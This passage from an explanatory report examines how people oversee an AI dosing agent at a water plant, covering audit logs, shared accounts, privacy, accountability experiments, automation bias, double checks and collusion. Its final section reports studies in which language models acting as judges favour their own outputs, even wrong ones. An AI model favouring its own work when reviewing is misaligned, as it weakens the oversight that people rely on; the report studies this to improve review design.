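That is reasonable for a weighing machine, because its faults have little to do with what the checker believes. It would make less sense for an AI agent following the checker's own instructions, because both could miss a mistake in those instructions.

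Under the 2011 version of Europe's Annex 11, systems should record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when. A second operator or validated software must check critical data entered by hand. Only a Qualified Person, the expert EU law makes responsible for certifying each batch of medicine, may certify a batch in the system, and the system must identify that person.

From July to October 2025, the European Commission consulted on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The Annex 11 draft permitted shared accounts only for reading data. The Annex 22 draft excluded generative AI from critical manufacturing uses. It also applied separation of duties to building a model. Under the draft, anyone with access to the test data should stay out of training, or at least work alongside a colleague who hadn't seen that data. Consultation drafts often change, so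 a manufacturer needs the adopted wording before relying on either annex.

### Shared accounts in the control room

The security standards apply more directly to the water plant. They are based on individual identities, with some allowance for control rooms, where nobody should have to remember a password during an emergency.

SP 800-53 requires an organisation to identify and authenticate each user individually, and to link that identity to any process acting for the user. For systems in its high-security category, people who use a shared account must first authenticate as individuals. But NIST's guide for operational technology, SP 800-82, accepts identification by role, group or device where operators work as a single group, and it warns against letting a login obstruct local emergency actions.

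IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the series on whole systems, takes a similar approach. Its four security levels range from protection against casual or accidental misuse at level 1 to protection against skilled, well-funded attackers at level 4. Systems must identify and authenticate human users at every level, but they must identify each user uniquely only from level 2. The guidance also notes that control-room operators may act as a group. A shared account such as "Control-room-2" could therefore be acceptable at a plant that aims for level 1.

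| Requirement | Lowest NIST SP 800-53 baseline | Lowest IEC 62443-3-3 level |
|---|---|---|
| Identify each human user individually | Low | 2 |
| Be able to show that a particular person acted | High | 3 |
| Require two people to approve selected actions | None | 4 |

*Dual authorisation*, NIST's name for two-person approval, is optional. NIST presents it mainly as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the people involved to reduce collusion. SP 800-53 also has a separation of duties control, which starts at the moderate baseline. It requires organisations to choose which duties to separate and to set access rights to match. A plant could therefore meet it by separating maintenance from auditing, without requiring anyone other than the proposer to approve a chlorine dose.

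The guidance on dual approval in IEC 62443-3-3 gives the example of changing a set point in a critical industrial process, which would include a chlorine dose. A plant at level 2 or 3 would still have to choose to adopt dual approval itself. The guidance also advises against requiring two people when someone must act immediately to protect health or safety, as in an emergency shutdown.

NIST's non-repudiation control requires evidence that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. Evidence that Ruth's agent changed the dose could satisfy that wording without showing whether Ruth knew. At level 3, the IEC requirement refers to a human user, so it fits the investigator's question better. Neither requirement replaces a record that names both Ruth and the agent.

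The allowance for emergencies doesn't have to cover routine approvals. The plant could keep a shared display, let anyone press the stop button without logging in, and require a personal badge or key only when someone approves a new dose. Most of the operational reasons for a shared account are that staff need access to the screen and need to act quickly, and a planned dose change seldom depends on either.

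### What a court wants to see

A name in the log isn't enough to persuade a court that a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. It covers many cases in which an organisation says that an employee approved the software's recommendation, but not the choice of a chlorine dose, which isn't a decision about an individual.

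In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that people had made the decisions. It had told the lower court that software flagged suspicious behaviour, and that two members of a specialist team then had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The lower court accepted this account in 2021.

The appeal court, however, considered the human involvement little more than symbolic on the evidence before it. Uber had to prove real involvement, and describing a procedure with two people in it was not enough. It had not sufficiently shown what the employees knew, what qualified them to judge the cases or how they had actually assessed the drivers' circumstances.

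Identifying both employees would have made it possible to produce other evidence, such as each person's training, the material they examined, their authority to reject the software's finding and any reasons they gave. But the ruling was not based on missing names, and identifying the employees would not by itself have fixed the problem. The AI Act also requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, which an organisation can show only if it knows who they were.

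Later judgments of the EU's Court of Justice make it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of an automated process. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a credit agency produced scores that lenders used to decide whether to grant loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a named bank employee makes the final decision but almost always follows the score.

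In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court held that people affected by an automated decision are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. If a reviewer was really involved in the decision, her reasons may also help explain the result. If nobody kept a record of those reasons, the company may be able to name her but explain little about why she agreed.

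### Named logs as surveillance of staff

Logging every approval also creates a detailed record of people at work. The plant's log would show how quickly Ruth answers each request, when she takes a break and how often she disagrees with the agent. A manager could use this to rank supervisors, or to discipline someone who rejects more proposals than her colleagues. Staff might reasonably object to being monitored through a log that the plant introduced to oversee an AI system.

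The names in the log are personal data, so the GDPR applies. The AI Act leaves the GDPR and national employment law in place, and it allows countries to keep rules that protect workers better. In Germany, for example, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Osborne Clarke's text shows that employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace.

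Analysing the log with AI could bring further duties, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the plant used an AI tool to score supervisors by their approval records, that tool could itself be high-risk, even if the plant had collected the records for safety.

The plant could record a pseudonymous identifier such as "operator 4417", which is all that most analysts need, and keep the list that links it to Ruth somewhere else. The list would be opened only for an investigation. The plant could require two people to open it, perhaps an investigator and a staff representative, and log each time they did. Ruth's manager would have no access to the list.

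Financial rules already use a limited form of this idea. Some brokers let clients trade through the broker's own systems, and those clients may give their own clients access too. The European Commission's trading rules require the broker to distinguish the resulting streams of orders, but not to know who is behind each one. The broker can cut off one stream without holding a list of names.

Pseudonyms provide less privacy in a small team than they seem to. Suppose ten supervisors each work a random third of the plant's nights, and "operator 4417" has approved doses on five different nights. The chance that any other supervisor also worked all five is $(1/3)^5$, or about 0.4%. The probability that none of the other nine did is

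$$\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5\right)^9 \approx 0.96.$$

A manager with the duty roster would therefore have about a 96% chance of identifying the person without opening the protected list. Issuing new identifiers every week would make this harder, but it would hide a pattern that takes months to emerge. The plant could instead deny managers access to the approval log and analysts access to the roster. Under the GDPR, the plant must still treat the entries as personal data, because it can link them to people.

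Some legal duties also can't be met by recording only a code. Part 11 requires the signer's printed name in any readable copy of the record. The AI Act requires the "identification" of the people who verify a biometric match, and it is unclear from the wording whether a code would be enough if a protected list linked it to a name. A company that uses such codes should at least be able to produce the names when a regulator asks.

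People affected by a decision may want the names too. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank, who had also worked there, asked which employees had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked. He was entitled to their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. A company can therefore keep a log that names employees without showing every name to everyone who appears in its records.

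How long the plant keeps the list matters as much as who can open it. If it deletes the list after six months but keeps the log for five years, a later investigator can tell that one person gave several approvals but can't interview her. If it keeps both forever, supervisors may face questions about ordinary decisions long after anyone has a good reason to ask. The plant could delete old links on a fixed schedule, base that schedule on how long it might take to discover harm from a wrong dose, and suspend deletion for entries under investigation.

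## Experiments: whether being identified improves review

A log that names Ruth Adler reduces her privacy. One common justification is that she'll check the agent's proposals more carefully if her name is on the result. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea for decades, under different conditions. In some experiments, people knew that others could tell who had done what. In others, they also expected somebody to evaluate them or ask for an explanation. A name in the log makes Ruth identifiable, but it doesn't mean that anyone will ask her about a dose.

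### Effort, and when people think harder

The oldest evidence comes from *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979), in which students clapped and shouted as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. In one experiment, some students who believed they were shouting with others were actually shouting alone, so poor coordination couldn't explain any drop in volume. They still shouted at only 82% of their solo volume when they thought one other person was shouting, and 74% when they thought five others were. The researchers called this *social loafing*.

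Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) then tested whether people loaf because nobody can tell who contributed what. The loafing disappeared when students believed the experimenters could measure each person's noise even in a group. When students believed nobody could measure their individual noise, they made less effort even when cheering alone.

A login shared by the whole night shift is a little like a single microphone for the group, because neither shows what each person did. These experiments therefore give some reason to expect more effort from reviewers with individual accounts. The result for people cheering alone is also relevant, because Ruth is often the only reviewer on site. But review takes knowledge as well as effort, unlike shouting, and a supervisor who tries harder may still not know that 0.8 mg/L is too low for tonight's water.

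Being identified affects judgment less predictably than it affects effort. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments to somebody else. They concluded that this expectation encourages careful, self-critical thinking under fairly specific conditions. People need to learn that they will have to justify their judgment before they form an opinion, and they shouldn't know which answer the audience prefers. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision.

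When people do know, they tend to move towards that answer, which saves them the trouble of thinking. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments that they were right. Suppose the water plant's managers bought the dosing agent to save chlorine and complain whenever someone rejects its proposals. Recording Ruth's name could then make her more agreeable but no more careful. If she learns only after an incident that she must explain her approvals, she has a reason to defend them but can no longer improve them.

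Professionals conform, as students do. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with real account, research and creative staff from several agencies as participants. It reports that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. In a review of accountability at work, Hall (2015) lists studies that link it to squandered resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

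### People supervising a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or take the lack of a warning to mean nothing is wrong, without checking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes an explanation based on mental shortcuts from one based on too much trust. Naming reviewers might discourage lazy shortcuts, but it wouldn't correct a sincere belief that the machine's judgment is better than their own.

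*Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment by Skitka that shows how strong the bias can be. In a simulated flight task, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

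The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong recommendations. Excessive trust can't be the whole explanation, because students underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its recommendations were correct when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 without it.

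Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability would help on a similar task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who had to answer for another part of the job, such as keeping the symbol on target, did not benefit in the same way. At the plant, a named log may therefore produce faster approvals instead of better ones if managers judge supervisors by how quickly they clear the approval queue.

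The result did not clearly carry over to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights that included opportunities to make the same kinds of error. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment. It doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientiousness might explain both.

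Pilots may also differ from students because they already expect scrutiny, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Ruth is closer to the pilots, because she is a trained supervisor whose colleagues usually know who is on duty. Moving her from a shared login to an individual one may therefore change her behaviour less than the student experiments suggest.

Accountability may help most when the automated aid is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters had made accountable. A supervisor of a reliable agent rarely sees an error, so she has fewer chances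 to learn that checking is useful.

Expecting to justify a decision can also change behaviour other than checking. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent, and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. That half shared more. Cooperation with an agent may be desirable in a joint task, but an approver's job includes refusing some proposals.

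### Misuse of access

Reviewers can also do things they know are wrong, such as approving a change outside their authority. The closest evidence comes from the field of information systems, where researchers have tested whether visible identification discourages employees from opening records they have no legitimate reason to read.

*Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013) used written scenarios to test four features of a system: whether it identified the user, and whether the user knew about logging, knew about audits, and sensed that others were online. These features substantially reduced participants' stated intention to break the access rules.

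A follow-up, Vance, Lowry and Eggett's *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (2015), applied the idea to screen designs. More than 300 daily users of a sensitive records system saw a scenario with altered pictures of the system's interface. Designs that made users feel identifiable, monitored, open to evaluation or in the presence of others raised their sense of accountability and lowered their intention to break the rules.

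The participants in the second study knew the system well, which makes the scenarios more realistic. But both studies measured what people said they would do, and an employee tempted to look up a neighbour's file may behave differently from one filling in a survey. Both studies also asked about obeying a known rule. Displaying "You are signed in as Ruth Adler" beside the approval button might well discourage her from approving a change reserved for a manager, but it wouldn't help her notice a faulty chlorine probe.

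### What happens when the machine's advice stays on file

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) varied the record itself. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three sessions, the radiologists also saw an "AI" result of "normal" or "abnormal" that a researcher had actually chosen. Twelve of these results were deliberately wrong.

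The radiologists were told either that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file or that they wouldn't. In a fourth condition, the results stayed on file and the supposed AI also drew a box around anything suspicious. The table covers only cases where the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Cancers not followed up after a wrong "normal" | Needless follow-ups after a wrong "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
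| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI advice caused most of the increase in errors, whether the advice was kept on file or deleted. Keeping it seemed to increase errors slightly more. The difference between keeping and deleting was statistically significant for needless follow-ups ($p = 0.03$) but not for missed cancers ($p = 0.13$). Bernstein and colleagues infer that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement will be recorded.

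The evidence for that inference is thin. The analysis included five radiologists, so each condition had 40 readings with a wrong "abnormal" and 20 with a wrong "normal". The gap of 5.5 percentage points in needless follow-ups is about two readings, and the gap in missed cancers is about one. All six original participants were among the paper's authors, although they didn't know the experiment's real purpose until afterwards. The researchers excluded one from the analysis for doubting the cover story and not noticing the instruction about keeping or deleting results.

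The experiment varied whether a later reader could compare the radiologist's decision with the AI's. It did not also test naming, because the experimenter knew who each radiologist was in every session and told them all that he would compare their performance. An approval log for an AI agent normally makes the comparison between human and AI possible, because it has to store both the proposal and the approver's answer. Hospitals also have to choose whether to allow that comparison, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some keep AI findings permanently on their stored images.

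The box had a larger apparent effect on missed cancers than deletion did. It may have let the radiologists give more attention to images without a box, but practice could also have helped, because the session with boxes always came last. A screen that shows which probe reading led to the proposal might help Ruth more than changing how the log handles her name.

### Following the machine for cover

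The objection to naming reviewers is that they may protect themselves if they fear blame. A reviewer may follow the machine because its advice gives her an excuse, or avoid intervening at all because others will know that she did it. The X-ray experiment weakly supports this objection. Studies of how people assign blame offer more support, because they suggest that the fear is reasonable.

In a series of experiments, Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had also missed the bleed than if it had caught it. Baird described the incentive this creates: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

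Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a different case on 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. They then rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

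| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accept | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Reject | Unusual | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose | Accept | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Reject | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In the first and last rows, the doctor gives the standard dose and the patient comes to harm, but both groups rated the doctor as less reasonable if the AI had advised something else. The physicians' ratings were also lower in that case, at 5.79 compared with 6.03, but the difference was not significant. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, all three groups gave statistically equivalent ratings to accepting and rejecting its advice. If people judged Ruth in the same way, she would gain no protection by accepting an unusual cut in chlorine. She would have more reason to worry about rejecting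 a proposal that matched the plant's normal practice.

These ratings come from individuals who judged imaginary cases without discussing them with other jurors. They show what a doctor might fear but don't measure what doctors do. Evidence of how people assign blame after real failures has to come from case reports.

A simple calculation shows how such fears could make a named reviewer worse. Let $p$ be Ruth's estimate of the probability that a proposal is wrong, $L_A$ the loss if she approves a wrong proposal, and $L_R$ the loss if she rejects a sound one. Rejecting has the lower expected loss when $pL_A > (1-p)L_R$, which means

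$$p > \frac{L_R}{L_A + L_R}.$$

Suppose the plant loses 9 units from a wrong approval and 1 from a needless rejection. Ruth should reject any proposal with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the log records her name, and she expects blame worth 3 units for a wrong approval, since the agent made the same mistake, but 7 for a needless rejection, since that mistake was hers alone. Adding this blame to the plant's losses gives her totals of 12 and 8, which raises her threshold to 40%. She will approve a proposal she thinks has a 25% chance of being wrong, although rejecting it would be better for the plant.

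Blame can also make her reject too much. If she expects 10 units of blame for a wrong approval and none for a needless rejection, her threshold falls to 5%. If blame is in the same 9-to-1 proportion as the harm, the threshold stays at 10%, and naming her only gives her a stronger reason to estimate $p$ carefully. So the effect of naming her depends heavily on what managers punish.

### Judging how she decided

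The usual reply is that an organisation should hold reviewers accountable for the process, not the outcome. Under process accountability, Ruth answers for whether she compared the probes, considered the flow rate and gave a sensible reason, even if the dose turned out to be wrong. A reviewer who did all of that and was unlucky has nothing to hide, so she has less need to rely on the machine's authority. Lerner and Tetlock's review supports this distinction.

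People who judge a mistake do seem to take the process into account. In a study published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The error and the harm were the same in both versions of the case, but in one she looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other she looked before and after. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. At the plant, Ruth could record her own choice of dose before she sees the agent's proposal, which would give her a defence that doesn't depend on agreeing with it.

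Evidence about the AI's error rate can also help the reviewer. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the mock jurors sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Only a third did when told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. If the plant keeps the agent's error rate with its approval records, anyone who later judges Ruth's decision can see how reliable the agent was.

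It is less clear whether process accountability improves the decisions themselves. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. Having to justify them changed neither people's accuracy nor the way they reached their judgments, but it made them less confident. Lower confidence could lead Ruth to look again or to defer to the agent. The researchers acknowledge that their manipulation may have been too weak, but a short text box marked "reason for approval" is probably not much stronger.

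A reviewer also needs the means to follow a better process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a condition called *tracing*, under which a person can bear responsibility for a system's behaviour only if she understood the system and could influence it. It argues that a manager who can do neither fails this condition, even if the organisation has named him as responsible. If Ruth has no second probe to consult and no time to take a sample, asking her to justify her process will mostly make her better at writing justifications.

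None of these experiments compared AI approvals under a personal name with approvals under a shared account. The plant could make that comparison in a simulator, with the same screens, the same wrong proposals and the same follow-up questions for everyone. It would need about 900 wrong proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed errors from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, and more if a few supervisors supplied most of the decisions. It should also include sound proposals and count how many of those reviewers reject, because someone who rejects every proposal would miss no errors.

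## Experiments: whether a second reviewer catches more errors

Careful supervisors still miss things, so the water plant might have a colleague check every large dose change that Ruth Adler approves. Hospitals have a similar rule that two nurses must verify a drug before one of them gives it. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy without testing whether it worked at the bedside. Researchers have since tested it, and their results help show what a second approver might add.

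### Planted errors on a simulated ward

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treat a simulated patient. About half the pairs had to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check. The rest gave midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. The researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose in each case and watched whether the nurses noticed.

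| Planted error | Noticed with a single check | Noticed with a double check | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.9 to 27.7) |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

The intervals are very wide because the dose result compares 2 pairs out of 22 with 7 out of 21. In their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues also point out that nurses may be more willing to double-check insulin than midazolam whatever the policy, so the choice of drugs could explain part of the difference. Two-thirds of the pairs who did double-check still missed the wrong dose, which is the kind of error the plant worries about.

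A larger trial avoided the problem with the drugs by having the same nurses do both single and double checking. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, randomising the order of the conditions and the sets of drugs. The nurses had 640 chances to detect an error.

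| Nurses | Errors detected, single check | Errors detected, independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Overall, the second nurse caught roughly one extra error in every nine. The whole gain came from the experienced nurses. The fall among early-career nurses could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed no sign that a second check helped them. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

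The pairs in these figures fell short of the ideal in the joint-miss formula. A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses each kept up that performance and missed errors independently, both would miss about 11% of errors. The pairs missed 22%, so they achieved about half of the improvement expected from independent checks. Part of the shortfall is probably due to errors that are hard for everybody to see. Social loafing also accounts for some of it, because early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair.

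In her opinion piece, Westbrook describes the same trial as showing that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This seems to contradict the table, which shows that pairs found more errors. Her description makes sense only if it refers to the errors each nurse in a pair detected individually, rather than the pair's combined total.

### Independent and primed checks

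In an *independent* check, the second person works from the original information without knowing what the first person concluded. In a *primed* check, the second person is told the first person's answer. If Ruth asks a colleague "what dose would you set for this water?", he has to work it out. If she asks "I make it 0.8, do you agree?", he is likely to look for reasons why 0.8 is right.

People normally prime the second checker. In a study published in 2021, Westbrook's team observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a Sydney children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double checks for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do them. Observers saw an independent check for 36 of the 3,563, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse told the other something about what she was meant to check.

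These mostly primed checks made no measurable difference. The observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The rates are high because they include departures from the hospital's own procedures, most of which would do little harm. The study doesn't show whether independent checks work, because hardly anyone did one and the comparison group was small (231 doses). It does show that a hospital can have a clear written policy and high compliance, yet get almost none of the behaviour the policy asks for.

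By contrast, where the policy left the second check optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to have a colleague check and 37 when they didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for the nurse's experience and other factors. A plausible reason is that people ask for a second opinion when they are unsure, so the colleague has a real question to answer. But the checks were not randomly assigned, and nurses who ask for help may be more careful in other ways.

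Evidence from other hospitals is limited. Koyama and colleagues found thirteen studies and rated three as good. Two of those three compared error rates, and only one found a significant reduction. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients. The biggest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards and recorded 2.12 errors per thousand doses with double checks and 2.98 without. At those rates, it takes about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error. This estimate may be unreliable because the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports and errors fell on all the wards during the trial.

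Another trial, of 5,238 insulin injections, illustrates why analysts need to know who did what. Double checking at first seemed to cut the odds of an error by 28%. After the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections, the estimated reduction fell to 15% and was no longer statistically significant. They could not have made this correction from a log that listed only "nurse" or "control-room-2".

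Westbrook cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. But a rare catastrophe that a second nurse would have prevented might not show up in one unit, and preventing such catastrophes is the main reason for the rule.

She concludes that hospitals should let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* still supports double checks, but fewer of them and done well. It cites an experiment in which nurses acting as second checkers used a checklist to look for drugs meant for the wrong patient. They caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. A second approver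 at the plant would do better with a prompt to compare the two probes and read the flow rate than with "Please check this".

Even when two checkers follow the rule on independence, the same confusing label can mislead them both, or the same noise can distract them both (Pfeiffer, 2020). Records also don't show whether a check was independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, warns that a documented check may have been anything from separate verification to a quick confirmation.

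### Two people watching one machine

Nurses check each other's work, but Ruth and her colleague would both be checking an AI system's work, so it matters whether two people resist automation bias better than one. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, using both students and professional pilots. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow contradicted advice, but no less likely to miss unannounced events.

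If two people's misses were at all independent, a two-person crew should have missed fewer errors than one person working alone. Crews did not, which suggests that either both members trusted the automation on the same occasions or each left the checking to the other.

Experiments in Berlin looked at the second possibility directly. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, 46 people acted as operators of a simulated chemical plant, a job that included cross-checking an automated process. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less often than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. A third group also believed they had a crewmate, but expected the experimenters to track each person's monitoring and report it back to them. This group didn't cut back on checking in the same way. *Redundant Automation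 Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which sharing responsibility again reduced checking.

Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, the feeling of being less responsible for a duty because others share it. In its best-known demonstration, Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were.

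The other listeners were recordings. If they had been real people who behaved in the same way, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one person helped would have been 85% with one listener, $1 - 0.38^2 \approx 86\%$ with two and $1 - 0.69^5 \approx 84\%$ with five. Since adding people barely changes the chance of help, a plant that lets any of five operators stop the AI system should still decide whose job it is to watch it.

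Taking turns may work better than watching together, if the second person can't see the first one's verdict. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which one person inspected after another. Second inspectors made less effort when they could see the results of a highly reliable first inspector, but not when those results were hidden. The teams beat people working alone in both cases. In the 2024 study itself, people searched simulated mammograms for rare targets. When the first inspector's results were hidden, neither inspector made less effort or found fewer targets than someone working alone.

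Approval software could easily copy this by showing the second approver the agent's proposal and the probe readings, and revealing Ruth's answer only after he had recorded his own. Most approval screens instead list who has already approved, which is convenient but primes every later approver.

### Comparing faces

The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm some biometric matches. This relies on their ability to match photographs of strangers, which is harder than most people think. In Dowsett and Burton's *Unfamiliar Face Matching* (2015), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, both alone and in pairs. Pairs were more accurate than individuals. Weaker performers benefited most, and they kept some of the benefit when they worked alone again.

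Those pairs discussed each face together, while the Act requires separate verification. *Crowd Effects in Unfamiliar Face Matching* (White, Burton and colleagues, 2013) came closer to this by combining judgments that people had made on their own, and it also found a gain in accuracy. But pooling judgments differs from requiring two guards at the stadium to confirm a match. Like any second approval, the extra confirmation lets fewer false matches through but rejects more true ones. That is probably a good tradeoff for a rule meant to protect people from wrongful identification.

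The guards, though, see the two photographs after a system has flagged them as a match. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people became less accurate when an on-screen label gave the wrong answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, had several hundred volunteers rate how similar two faces were after seeing somebody else's decision about them. Seeing the decision shifted ratings by about a full step on the scale. The shift was the same whether volunteers were told the decision came from a computer or a person, even though they said they trusted people less.

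Volunteers who saw labels were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, so they hadn't stopped looking at the faces. The labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match.

This is a problem for two-person verification, because both guards see the same label. If the word "match" lowers the first guard's standard, it lowers the second's too, and they make the same mistakes more often. The label is also always "match", because the system calls the guards only when it detects a possible match. An operator could counter this by mixing in pairs of photographs known to show different people, so that "no" is sometimes the right answer and the operator can measure how often each guard gives it.

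### When both people stand to gain

So far we have assumed that the second person is honest. Some laboratory results are evidence against security theory's prediction that a two-person rule makes fraud harder because the proposer has to find an accomplice. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, used a standard bribery game and found more corruption when two officials had to decide together than when one decided alone.

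Weisel and Shalvi's *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015) suggests how that could happen. One player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then did the same. Both earned money only if the reports matched. Honest pairs would report a match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported one about 82% of the time. People who rolled both dice alone also cheated, but less, reporting a match about 55% of the time. People seem to find it easier to excuse a lie that also benefits a partner, because it can feel like cooperation.

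An approver who gains nothing from the decision is in a very different position from the players in these games. In the die-rolling game, nobody was supposed to object and nobody could be caught. The experiments therefore don't show that a second approver encourages fraud, but they do show that much depends on how the plant pays people. If Ruth and her colleague share a bonus for saving chlorine, the second signature on a low dose is a much weaker check than it appears.

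### AI models as the second reviewer

An AI model costs less than a second person and is available at any hour, and some products already send approvals to a model instead of a person. But early research on models as judges gave reasons to worry. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered just as good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing.

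Both models are long out of date, and later work complicates the finding. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Chen, Wei and colleagues, used questions with checkable answers. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But they also tended to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong, which are the cases that matter for an approver.

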